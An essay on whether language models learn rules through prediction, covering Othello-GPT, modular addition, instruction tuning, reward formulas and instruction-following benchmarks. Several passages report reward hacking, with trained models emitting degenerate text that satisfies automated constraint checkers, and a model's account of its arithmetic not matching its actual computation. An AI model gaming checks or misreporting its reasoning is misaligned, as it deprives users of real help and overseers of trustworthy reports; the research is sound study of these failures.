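The statistician Andrew Gelman draws on his own experience to dispute Hinton's argument. In *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"* (2023), he says that much of his talk in meetings is loose association, in which one remark reminds him of another. It sounds fluent and is often useful, but it feels quite different from working something out logically. A commenter on the post identified what is probably the weakest point in Hinton's argument, the assumption that understanding is the only way to predict well. Someone who doubts that chatbots understand could equally conclude from their success that good prediction is possible without understanding.

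Sutskever's detective novel example suggests that the incentive to understand can be tiny. If the novel has 100,000 tokens and eight equally likely suspects, solving the mystery saves 3 bits (log₂ 8) when the name appears, or 0.00003 bits per token. A model could save as much by predicting commas slightly better. The incentive to learn addition is larger because one short procedure improves the prediction of many answers. The argument is therefore strongest for rules that are simple and come up often.

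The view also doesn't cover which rules a model will obey. For example, a model that has learned how French works can still reply to a French question in English. In the same conversation, Sutskever said that an assistant that follows certain rules "requires additional training". NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) reports that he described a second stage of training, in which developers communicate what they want from the model.

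### The board inside Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) tested the argument on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs that it traps. Every move must flip at least one disc. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of the discs already on the board, which change with every move and do not appear in a list of moves.

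The researchers trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games made of random legal moves. It received only lists of squares, such as "E3", without the rules or the layout of the board. On games it had not seen, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorization, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. On games with that opening, the copy's top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time.

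Li and colleagues then tested whether Othello-GPT represented the board internally. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to work out from the model's internal numbers whether each square was empty, black or white. At the best layer, the probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares. A powerful probe might reconstruct the board on its own from traces of the moves, so they also trained one on an untrained copy of the model. That probe was wrong about a quarter of the time, which suggests that Othello-GPT had learned to represent the board during training.

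A model could still contain this information without using it. The researchers therefore changed the internal numbers until the probe's output for one square switched colour, for example from white to black, and left the list of moves alone. The change made different moves legal, and the researchers found they could control the model's predictions this way. This is much stronger evidence that the model uses the information than the probe's accuracy is, just as changing an instruction is a better test of whether a model follows it than checking whether the output conforms to it.

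Linear probes, which only add up weighted numbers, had done badly, with error rates above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explained why. Othello-GPT tracked which discs belonged to the player about to move, so a linear probe could read the board once researchers trained it to label discs "mine" or "yours" instead of "black" or "white". Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the work with seven language models and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy.

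Othello is close to an ideal case for the argument because its rules never change and every game in the training data obeys them. Even so, a version of the model trained on the much smaller number of championship games made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time. Results are also less encouraging for larger systems of rules. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) cites work by Vafa and colleagues in which transformers trained on sequences from board games and city maps did not reconstruct the full underlying system.

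### An addition algorithm in a network's weights

Othello-GPT's internal board represents the state of the game, which the rules apply to. In models trained on a simpler task, researchers have also found the calculation that carries out the rule. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. In their main network's task, numbers wrapped around at 113, so 60 + 70 = 17. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

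Nanda and colleagues worked out from the network's weights how it added. It converts each number to an angle, as if marking it on a circle, and stores the sine and cosine of that angle. For a number a, the angle is w × a, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. It then combines the two angles with a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)

A matching formula gives the sine. Finally, the network scores every possible answer c by calculating

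cos(w(a + b − c))

This has its highest value, 1, when c is the correct answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

One value of k is not enough in practice. With k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high has a cosine of 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer's 1. The network mainly used five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added the results. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the answer that is 8 too high would score about 1.4.

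The researchers checked this account by removing parts of the calculation. Accuracy fell to chance without the five key frequencies, but removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved performance. This is strong evidence that a network trained on examples can learn a general procedure.

The network first memorized the training sums, getting nearly all of them right while still failing on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums climbed to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the general procedure had developed gradually before the jump, which came as the network lost what it had memorized. Grokking did not happen without regularization, in this case a penalty on large parameters. The network could already predict its training data almost perfectly by memorizing it, so whether training favors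 a rule over memorization depends partly on how developers set it up.

Other details of the training matter too. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing the training settings produced different mechanisms for the same sums. A rule that a network has learned can also be hard to recognize. Networks that multiply on a clock seemed to use a much messier method than networks that add, until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analysed them with mathematics suited to multiplication. They turn multiplication into addition, as a slide rule does. On a clock with 7 positions, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 can be found by adding the exponents to get 3⁶, which is 1. Like the failed linear probes in the Othello work, this result is a reason for caution when researchers report that they looked for a rule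 and found none.

### Arithmetic by partial heuristics

These small networks were trained on only one task. Language models learn arithmetic along with everything else in their training text, and they seem to do it less neatly. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) calls their method a "bag of heuristics". Many neurons each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and raise the scores of a few possible answers. One neuron, for example, responds when the result is between 4 and 6, and raises the scores of "5", "05" and "005". Although a neuron like this cannot do the sum, many of them together can make the correct answer the most probable.

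*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic in 2025, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the usual method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. This mismatch is a good reason not to treat a model's explanation as a record of its calculation.

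The method in the Anthropic study is more precise than it sounds. If the estimate places the sum somewhere from 88 to 97 and the last digit is 5, the sum must be 95. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one with a given last digit, so the method always works when the estimate is that narrow. For longer numbers, it is harder to estimate the sum that closely, and the last digit alone leaves too many possibilities.

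Whether a set of heuristics counts as a rule depends on how many cases it covers. Nanda's network combined five partial signals, each unreliable by itself, but we readily call the result an algorithm because together they work for nearly every pair of numbers. A child who adds on paper also uses memorized facts, such as 6 + 9 = 15, but has a procedure that extends them to numbers of any length. A set of heuristics that handles five-digit sums but fails at 35 digits, as Qwen3-32B often did when Barman and colleagues tested it, is at best a rule for short numbers.

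This means an operator can infer little about whether a model will fail on unusual cases from its success on familiar ones. For example, a model might have heuristics that keep its replies short when users ask simple questions, but none that do so when the questions are complicated. Its replies to complicated questions could still run too long, whether the operator calls those heuristics a rule or a habit.

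### Why low loss does not settle what was learned

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, argue that even perfect prediction does not determine how a model will extend a rule to new cases. Their example is a language of strings such as "ab", "aabb" and "aaabbb", in which some a's are followed by the same number of b's. Every string satisfies two rules: it has equal numbers of a's and b's, and no a comes after a b.

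Suppose that a model trained on this language has to continue "abaa". It is too late to satisfy the rule about order, but adding "bb" would still make the numbers equal. The training text does not show whether this is the right thing to do, because "abaa" never occurs in it. In that text, the probability of any next token is

P(next token | "abaa") = P("abaa" followed by that token) / P("abaa") = 0 / 0

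which is undefined. Two models can therefore make identical predictions on every string in the language, reach the same lowest possible loss, and continue "abaa" differently. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, meaning that no amount of data of this kind could tell the two models apart.

Reizinger and colleagues trained a small transformer on the language and gave it openings that broke the rule about order. It made the numbers equal in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 training runs, compared with 0% before training. They then trained two more versions with an extra signal about such openings, one designed to help and one to mislead. All three versions reached the same loss on ordinary strings, but they differed widely in how often they kept the rule about numbers. Since the loss was the same whether or not a model kept this rule, the 43.7% must come from inductive biases, the tendencies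 of a network's design and training method to favour some solutions over others. *Paper Reflection* (2025) reports that most of the types of network the team tried also kept the rule about numbers after the rule about order had been broken.

Almost no sequence is impossible in real text, but very rare ones cause nearly the same problem. Suppose a certain kind of prompt accounts for one in a billion tokens. A model that gives the right continuation a probability of 0.01 has a loss 6.6 bits higher each time than a better model that gives it 1. This raises its average loss by less than a hundred-millionth of a bit, which is too little to notice. Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result about in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Under their assumptions about the training text, a model can come arbitrarily close to the best possible loss and still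 lack this ability.

This seems to me to be out of place for obedience only if operators stick to common requests, and they do not.

A system prompt and a user's request often form a combined text that appeared in no training document, so a low loss on ordinary documents gives little assurance that a model will handle that text well. This counts against the strongest form of Sutskever's claim. It does not show that models fail to learn rules, since the small transformer followed one of its two rules far more often than chance. Sutskever has since become more critical of how models handle new cases, telling Patel in November 2025 that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people".

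### Unfamiliar languages and generic statements

Gupta and colleagues tested how well language models find rules that are unlikely to be in their training data. They generated random artificial languages from simple machines with three internal states. Each machine reads a string of a's, b's and c's one letter at a time, changes state according to a fixed table, and outputs 1 or 0 depending on its state. In one task, a model saw 30 letters with the first 29 outputs and had to predict the last output. In the other, it saw 30 valid strings and had to complete a new one. The researchers compared the models with n-gram predictors that used only the symbols in the prompt.

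| Predictor | Predicting the last output | Completing a string |
|---|---|---|
| 6-gram | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| 4-gram | 91.1% | 89.6% |
| Best language model on each task, without an explanation | 88.7% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5, without an explanation | 83.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5, with the kind of machine explained | 96.7% | 87.5% |
| Trying every possible machine | 96.4% | 100.0% |

No language model matched the 4-gram predictor when the prompt simply presented the symbols. Larger models didn't do much better than smaller ones, and the best result on the first task came from a model with only 7 billion parameters. One of the machines added up its letters on a clock with three positions, a smaller version of the sums that Nanda's network learned. The researchers found that none of 60 written explanations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet described this addition. The model mostly relied on short-range patterns, such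 as the letter a leaving the output unchanged.

When the researchers told GPT-5 what kind of machine was producing the symbols, but not which one, it did as well on the first task as a method that tries every possibility. So GPT-5 could find and apply the rule, but it did not do so when the prompt gave no hint that there was one. The researchers tested it on only 30 languages, and stronger models have come out since. Operators usually state their rules, so the test with an explanation is more like ordinary instruction following, while the test without one is closer to expecting a model to infer an unstated policy from examples.

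Another kind of test measures whether models can distinguish what is true in principle from what is merely common. Airplanes have wings because they are airplanes, but most carry passengers for other reasons. The sentences "airplanes have wings" and "airplanes have passengers" have the same form, so some psychologists have argued that nobody could learn this distinction from associations between words. *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction* (Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2024) reports ratings of 208 such statements from 84 people, on a scale from −3 (false) to +3 (true). Adding "because they are airplanes" lowered the average rating from 2.9 to 2.6 for wings and from 1.8 to 0.6 for passengers.

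The researchers then looked for the same distinction in eight language models, while allowing for how common people judged each property to be. The distinction largely disappeared in six small models from 2018 and 2019, was barely detectable in GPT-3.5, and was clear in GPT-4, whose ratings also agreed best with people's. We would expect this pattern if better prediction leads models to learn more than simple frequency. But the researchers tested the models differently. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for ratings directly, and scored the older models by how similar their internal vectors for the thing and the property were. GPT-4 had also gone through post-training, and its training data is secret. The study shows that a language model can draw the distinction, but we can't tell from it whether the model learned to do so from prediction alone.

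### Computer-checked proofs

Formal mathematics provides harder examples of rule-governed work. Every step in a formal proof must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a program called a proof checker rejects any step that does not. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how, a month later, agents directed by Axiom Math's staff took 24 days to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages.

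The problems were new, so AlphaProof could not copy published solutions. Text that only resembled a proof would have failed the check. A system that had learned only which words tend to occur together probably could not have solved these problems.

We can learn much less from the finished proofs about how many invalid steps AlphaProof tried. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently. Without a checker, the chance of getting them all right is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than one in 10⁴⁵. With a checker that rejects every invalid step and lets the model try again, the model needs an average of about 1,111 attempts at individual steps to finish a proof with no invalid steps, even though it still gets about 10% of those attempts wrong.

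Developers also train models by rewarding them for mathematics that a program can check, so pretraining does not fully explain these proofs. Few everyday instructions can be checked this way. If an operator tells a model never to reveal a password, a 90% success rate is a serious problem, because the model cannot take back the password once a user has read it.

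## The view that following instructions is a separately trained skill

OpenAI trained a 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 to follow instructions and compared it with the original 175-billion-parameter base model. Human raters preferred the smaller model's answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) attribute this to a difference in training objectives. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next token on web pages, which is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, and enlarging a model trained on the first task does not automatically make it better at the second.

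On this view, a base model may be able to write a hundred-word summary and still write three hundred words when asked for one hundred, because pretraining didn't teach it to treat a stated limit as binding. Developers have to teach that afterwards. When a model breaks a rule it could have kept, the likely cause is that the training examples didn't cover that kind of rule or that training rewarded something else. This would help explain why models that all began as text predictors differ tenfold on everyday questions like the one about the car wash.

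### From task collections to ranked instructions

The first step was instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took a Google base model with 137 billion parameters and 62 existing datasets, and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. They sorted the datasets into twelve groups, such as translation and reading comprehension, and tested the model only on groups left out of its training. The resulting model, FLAN, beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when the prompts contained no worked examples.

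Wei and colleagues tested whether FLAN had improved simply by practising many tasks. They trained one copy on inputs and outputs without instructions, and another with the name of the dataset in place of the instruction. Both did substantially worse than FLAN on unseen tasks. The second copy did worse even when the test prompts also used dataset names, so an unfamiliar prompt format does not explain the result. Instruction tuning improved the two largest models on unseen tasks but harmed those with 8 billion parameters or fewer, perhaps because learning the training tasks used up their capacity.

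Another model from 2021, T0, came from the same idea, with over 60 datasets and hundreds of handwritten prompts. Most of these datasets were exercises with short answers that are easy to score. OpenAI's customers mainly wanted help with writing and brainstorming, so Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to show the model what a good answer looked like. The contractors' demonstrations, for about 13,000 prompts, served for supervised fine-tuning. The contractors also ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to each of 33,000 prompts. From these rankings, the team trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number r. The difference between two answers' numbers predicts which one a rater would choose:

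P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Finally, reinforcement learning made answers with a high reward more probable. In 85% of comparisons, raters preferred the largest of the resulting InstructGPT models to GPT-3. This fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt contained worked examples. Raters also preferred the model to versions of GPT-3 tuned on the FLAN and T0 datasets nearly 80% of the time, although it had an advantage because its training prompts came from the same source as the test prompts. Raters also reward clarity and tone, so these percentages are not compliance rates. But the InstructGPT models followed explicit limits, such as "two paragraphs or less", more often than GPT-3. They also sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although over 96% of their training data was in English.

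Next, developers had to decide whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues compared language models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, because the models give a stranger's text as much authority as the operator's. They proposed training models to defer to the more privileged instruction. Wallace and colleagues generated artificial conflicts between three levels of privilege and trained GPT-3.5 on them, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which extends the method to five levels and trains for a wider margin of preference when the conflicting levels are further apart. However well such rankings hold in tests, ranking instructions is probably the clearest example of a skill that a model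 has to learn after pretraining, because ordinary web text contains little that would teach it to put an operator's instructions above a user's.

### How rewards change the old probabilities

A reward model only approximates what people want, and training can drift toward odd answers that happen to score well. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model they had started with. For answers y to a given prompt, the training maximizes the average of

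reward(y) − β × ln [ new(y) / old(y) ]

Here old(y) is the starting model's probability for the answer, new(y) is its probability in the model being trained, and β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. Because reward(y) is the same as β × ln exp(reward(y)/β), we can rewrite this as

−β × ln [ new(y) / (old(y) × exp(reward(y)/β)) ]

The average is highest when the top and bottom of the fraction are in the same proportion for every answer. At the optimum, therefore,

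new(y) ∝ old(y) × exp(reward(y)/β)

Suppose the starting model follows an instruction 2% of the time, β is 0.1, and all answers that follow the instruction earn one reward and all others earn a lower one. The odds of compliance start at 1 to 49. To reach 99% compliance, they must rise to 99 to 1, a factor of 49 × 99 = 4,851. This requires a gap between the two rewards of 0.1 × ln 4,851, or about 0.85. The table gives the gaps for other cases.

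| Compliance before training | Reward gap for 99% | Reward gap for 99.99% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 2% | 0.85 | 1.31 |
| 0.01% | 1.38 | 1.84 |

These gaps are small. By the formula for raters' choices, a gap of 0.85 means that raters prefer the obedient answer about 70% of the time, and a gap of 1.31 means about 79%. Training can turn this fairly mild preference into almost perfect obedience. It can also reduce obedience if raters prefer answers that break the rule. For example, if they choose a charming but rule-breaking answer 55% of the time, the gap is −0.2, and compliance falls from 2% to about 0.3%. Post-training can therefore create disobedient habits, which researchers measure with the Inverse IFEval benchmark.

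The formula still includes the starting model's probabilities, which the reward must outweigh. With a reward gap of 0.85, an instruction that the starting model followed 2% of the time is followed 99% of the time after training, but one that it followed 0.02% of the time reaches only about 50%. So even if following instructions is a trained skill, this kind of training leaves it weaker where the required output was initially improbable, much as McCoy and colleagues would predict. Developers can correct this with a larger reward, but only if they know which instructions need it.

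The formula describes InstructGPT only approximately, because a real network cannot adjust the probability of every answer separately, and because this stage of its training also included some ordinary text.

Developers no longer always use the penalty. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, set β to 0 when they trained base models directly. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, used 0.001 by default. It is unclear which choice is more common among the leading models.

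Without the penalty, the best possible result is to give all the probability to the highest-reward answers, however improbable they used to be. Removing the penalty also removes the pull back toward ordinary, sensible answers. The old probabilities still affect how fast a model learns, because training can reward only the answers the model produces. Pyatkin and colleagues sampled 16 answers for each prompt. With that many samples, a model that obeys 2% of the time will produce at least one obedient answer for about 28% of prompts, while a model that obeys 0.01% of the time will do so for about one prompt in 600.

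### Training on rules that a program can check

OpenAI's raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. For some rules, such as a word limit or a required name, developers can instead base the reward on a checking program, as they do for arithmetic and code. Researchers can also use the same program to score a test. The best-known test of this kind is IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2023 and which covers 25 types of constraint. By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored over 80% on it.

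Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that models had learned these 25 types rather than how to follow constraints in general. They built IFBench, a test of 300 prompts with 58 new types. One requires twice as many statements as questions, and another requires every standard punctuation mark, including the interrobang (?!). GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two leading models of the time, scored below 50%. Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models overfit to the familiar constraints, meaning they had learned them too specifically.

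That comparison alone does not prove overfitting, because the researchers also chose hard constraints. A second experiment is more convincing because the type of constraint stayed the same. They trained a model on limits such as "at most 30 sentences", always with numbers between 20 and 40, and tested it on limits between 1 and 20. It consistently scored lower than models whose training had included the tested numbers. A person who understood "at most 30 sentences" would have no trouble with "at most 10". Training on a wider range worked as well as training on exactly the tested range, and often better, as we would expect if the failures come from gaps in the training examples.

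Pyatkin and colleagues then trained a version of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters that had already gone through instruction and preference tuning. They rewarded it for satisfying IFEval's constraints and 29 new types of constraint that did not overlap with IFBench's.

| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| IFBench constraints on words | 7.0 | 48.1 |
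| IFBench constraints on sentences | 13.3 | 36.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality | 33.5 | 21.3 |

The gains on IFBench are good evidence that compliance can be trained and that the training carries over to types of constraint the model had not practised. *VerIF* (2025) also reports that rewards for five types of constraint improved performance on most of the types in IFEval, including some outside the training set. The training method also matters. When Pyatkin and colleagues used the same prompts and checking programs to build pairs of good and bad answers for preference tuning, the model reached only 79.7% on IFEval, compared with 89.7% from direct rewards.

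Scores on AlpacaEval fell because the checking program does not assess the quality of the answer. In one of Pyatkin and colleagues' examples, the prompt was a problem about the price of flowers, with a list of words to include. The trained model ignored the problem and kept repeating the words. Yoon and colleagues found the same thing when a prompt asked the model to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times. Before training, the model gave a proper explanation within the limit, but afterwards its whole answer was "config", which also met the limit.

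This happens with leading models too. Yoon and colleagues asked DeepSeek V4 Pro a question, and three other models graded its answer 9.33 out of 10. When they added that the answer must include exactly five numbers, DeepSeek replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and the grade fell to 2.00. IFBench counts that reply as a success. Among the leading models they tested in 2026, those with higher compliance scores tended to give worse answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, measures instruction following with IFBench compliance alone, so a high score there can partly reflect answers that meet the constraint but are otherwise poor.

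Yoon and colleagues trace the problem to Bayes' rule. For a request x, a constraint c and an answer y,

P(y | x, c) ∝ P(c | y, x) × P(y | x)

The checking program rewards only the first factor, whether the answer satisfies the constraint. The reward does not include the second, how probable the answer would be for the request alone. In McCoy and colleagues' experiments, the tendency to produce probable text caused errors such as "others" for "otters". Here the same tendency helps keep an answer relevant, and training that leaves out this factor produces text that obeys the constraint but does not help the user.

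Adding a reward for probable text made answers worse, because the most probable text is often repetitive. In one model, answers grew from 485 tokens to 1,677 and their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91 out of 10. Yoon and colleagues' method, CALIF, instead gives a small bonus to answers whose probability falls in a moderate range. To set the range, the starting model writes one answer with the constraint and one without it. The probabilities of these two answers, given the request alone, are the ends of the range. Answers above it get no bonus. Across five small models, ordinary training on constraints raised average compliance on IFBench from 27% to 45% but lowered quality from 4.51 to 2.96. With CALIF, compliance reached 35% and quality was 4.59.

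Strengthening the penalty β was less successful. With β at 0.001, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's compliance rose from 22% to 41%, but its quality fell by almost half. With β at 0.05, quality held, but compliance reached only 23%. This gain is much smaller than the formula for the optimum predicts, since at that β a reward gap of 1 would multiply the odds of obedience by e²⁰, or about 485 million. The formula applies to the best possible result on the training prompts, but the actual training presumably stopped well short of that, and IFBench tests constraints that the model had not trained on.

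### What instruction tuning changes inside a model

The evidence so far suggests that instruction tuning mostly adjusts machinery that pretraining has already built, although a separate skill might be expected to need new machinery. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared three small base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They gave each model a false statement followed by the start of the same sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of". A model could continue with "basketball", following the prompt, or with the sport it had learned to associate with Messi in training.

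The base models followed the false statement 65% to 87% of the time, and the tuned models 22% to 37%. To find the cause, the researchers looked at attention heads, the units within each attention layer that weigh the earlier tokens in parallel. Eight or nine of the ten heads that mattered most were the same before and after tuning, though tuning had changed how strongly they acted. Suppressing five of the heads that favoured the prompt cut the base Gemma model's rate by 83 percentage points, while suppressing five random heads in similar layers made almost no difference on average.

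Oddly, training to follow users made the models less influenced by the user's text. Pandere and colleagues think the tuned models had become better at rejecting unsupported falsehoods. But the tuned models accepted the same false claim at least 88% of the time when it came in a longer passage with apparent evidence. The experiment tested statements of fact rather than commands, and it did not use the chat format in which tuned models normally receive instructions, so it does not show that obedience works through the same heads.

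Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, compared each layer's internal vectors with and without a system prompt in 17 tuned models with up to 72 billion parameters. They counted a layer as changed if the similarity between the vectors fell below 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the 14 smaller models, prompts that assigned a persona, such as a Shakespearean actor, changed 50% of the layers on average, and prompts about format changed 45%. Safety prompts changed 7%, hardly more than the 5% for prompts with almost no content. Yet a simple classifier could identify the kind of system prompt from the vectors at any layer with at least 85% accuracy, so the safety instruction was present throughout the network even though it changed little of the processing.

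Usama and Chang suggest that safety training rewards refusals only at the output, and so mostly affects the processing near the end. That may be right, but their test can't establish it. They did not include base models for comparison, so they did not measure what training had changed. They also used 100 general questions about facts, reasoning and writing. An instruction to refuse dangerous requests should barely change the answers to harmless questions, whereas a persona affects every answer. They also found that safety prompts and a prompt that removed all restrictions affected the layers in almost exactly the same pattern. However, their score measures how much the vectors change, not in which direction, so two opposite instructions could easily produce the same pattern.

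### Whether trained obedience is only another pattern

One objection to this view is that instruction tuning may teach models to recognize familiar tasks without teaching them to read the instruction. Webson and Pavlick tested this in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (2021). They gave models pairs of sentences, and the task was to judge whether the first implied the second. Some prompts asked for this clearly. Others asked something different, such as whether the text was sports news, or inserted an irrelevant remark about boiling bonito flakes.

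Given a few labelled examples, the models learned as fast with the irrelevant remarks as with clear instructions. Results with misleading instructions were mixed, and every model did better with clear instructions than with at least one kind of misleading instruction. Without examples, only T0++, the version of T0 trained on the most datasets, performed differently with each kind of prompt. But it did suspiciously well at judging implication when the prompt asked for something else. Kung and Peng raised the same doubt in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023), and found that removing task descriptions from the training prompts reduced performance less than expected.

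Part of this evidence is weaker than it looked because it lacked a comparison with people. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) gave people similar prompts. When the prompt was an irrelevant remark, people also tended to judge whether one sentence implied the other, so the same behaviour in a model is not a sign that it ignores instructions. When the prompt was misleading, people mostly did what it asked, while T0++ and Flan-T5, another instruction-tuned model, often still judged implication. GPT-4 was closer to people, though its results varied a lot from prompt to prompt. That improvement fits the idea that better training makes models follow instructions better, but GPT-4 was also a far larger model, and OpenAI has not said how it trained it.

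A more serious challenge is that models can learn to follow instructions from training that contains none. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter base model Llama 2 on 1,030 good answers with the questions removed. Another model then compared its responses with those of a version trained on both questions and answers. The answer-only version won 43% of the time, where 50% would mean they were equally good. The base model without this extra training won 2.4%. The link between a request and a suitable answer must therefore have come from pretraining. 80% of the time, the base model already gave the right answer to a request a higher probability than an answer to a different request, slightly more often than the instruction-tuned version did. Results were similar for an OLMo model whose developers had not deliberately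 included instruction data in its pretraining.

Hewitt and colleagues then trained models on a single task, such as writing poems or solving arithmetic problems. Most of these models could also write ordinary answers to unrelated requests, though not as well. The exception was the model trained only on chess games, which answered almost everything with chess moves. The researchers also got instruction following without any training, by multiplying the base model's probabilities by the output of three handwritten rules. The rules made the answer more likely to end as it got longer, discouraged repeated words, and raised or lowered the probabilities of 15 particular tokens. They raised the base model's win rate from 2.4% to 24.4%. The reward formula also multiplies old probabilities by a correction, and in this experiment a very crude correction was enough to produce instruction following.

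These tests measured whether answers were relevant and helpful, which is a weak test of instruction following. Once a model is writing answers, a recipe is a probable response to a request for one. Constraints are harder because they often rule out the most probable answer. Tülu 3, already trained on many instructions and preferences, satisfied only 7% of IFBench's constraints on words. Further training that rewarded it for satisfying other constraints raised that to 48%. Pretraining may therefore supply most of what a model needs to answer an ordinary request, while reliably following an unusual constraint depends much more on later training.

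## When an instruction contradicts what the model would otherwise say

The three views lead to different predictions when a stated rule forbids what a model would most likely write. If compliance depends on probability, models should break the rule more often when the forbidden output is more probable. If following instructions is a separately trained skill, a model may be good at a task and still fail to follow an unusual instruction about it. If models learn to apply rules in general, they should follow a clearly stated new rule about as easily as the familiar one. Researchers have tested these predictions by keeping the question the same, adding or changing an instruction, and counting how often the learned default still appears.

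### Forbidden words

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) reports the largest test with a simple ban. The test used 2,500 short prompts, each with one obvious one-word ending, such as "The capital of France is" or "Spill the". Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, received every prompt twice, once with a request for exactly one English word and once with that request plus a ban on the obvious word. Rana generated 16 answers to each prompt under the ban, 40,000 in all, and a program counted any answer containing the banned word as a violation.

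To measure the learned default, Rana calculated P₀, the probability that the answer's first word is the banned word when there is no ban. The same word can start with a capital letter or a space, which changes its tokens, so the calculation adds up all these forms:

P₀ = Σ P(form | prompt) × P(the word ends there | prompt, form)

The second factor excludes longer words, so "Paris" counts and "Parisian" does not.

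Violations became more common as P₀ rose. The curve that best fitted the 40,000 answers was

P(violation) = 1 / (1 + exp(2.95 − 2.76 × P₀))

The probability of a violation is about 6% when P₀ is 0.1 (exponent 2.674) and about 39% when P₀ is 0.9 (exponent 0.466). The actual violation rates were 5% for prompts with P₀ below 0.2 and 44% for those at 0.8 or above. So the ban had a large effect even on very probable words. For a word the model was certain to write without the ban, the curve predicts a 55% chance that the model avoids it with the ban.

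P₀ has a weaker effect than the plain Bayesian calculation predicts. In that calculation, a ban multiplies the odds of the word by a fixed factor. Raising P₀ from 0.1 to 0.9 multiplies those odds by 81, so the odds of a violation should rise by the same factor. On the fitted curve, the odds of a violation rise only about ninefold. This corresponds to a weight of about 0.5 on the prior in the formula that Kawada and Kellis used for proposed answers, and that weight is within the range they measured on arithmetic questions. The comparison is rough, because averaging over prompts where the ban's effectiveness varies widely also flattens the curve.

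The prompts differed a great deal. The curve fits the average violation rates in five ranges of P₀ well (R² = 0.93), but its pseudo-R² for single answers is only 0.165, which means that knowing P₀ reduces the logarithmic loss by 16.5% compared with always predicting the overall violation rate of about 23%. When the model always chose its most probable token, it broke the ban on 438 of the 903 prompts with P₀ of at least 0.8. An operator can therefore use P₀ to estimate how often a class of bans will fail, but P₀ is of little help in predicting whether a particular ban will.

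### What happens inside the model when a ban fails

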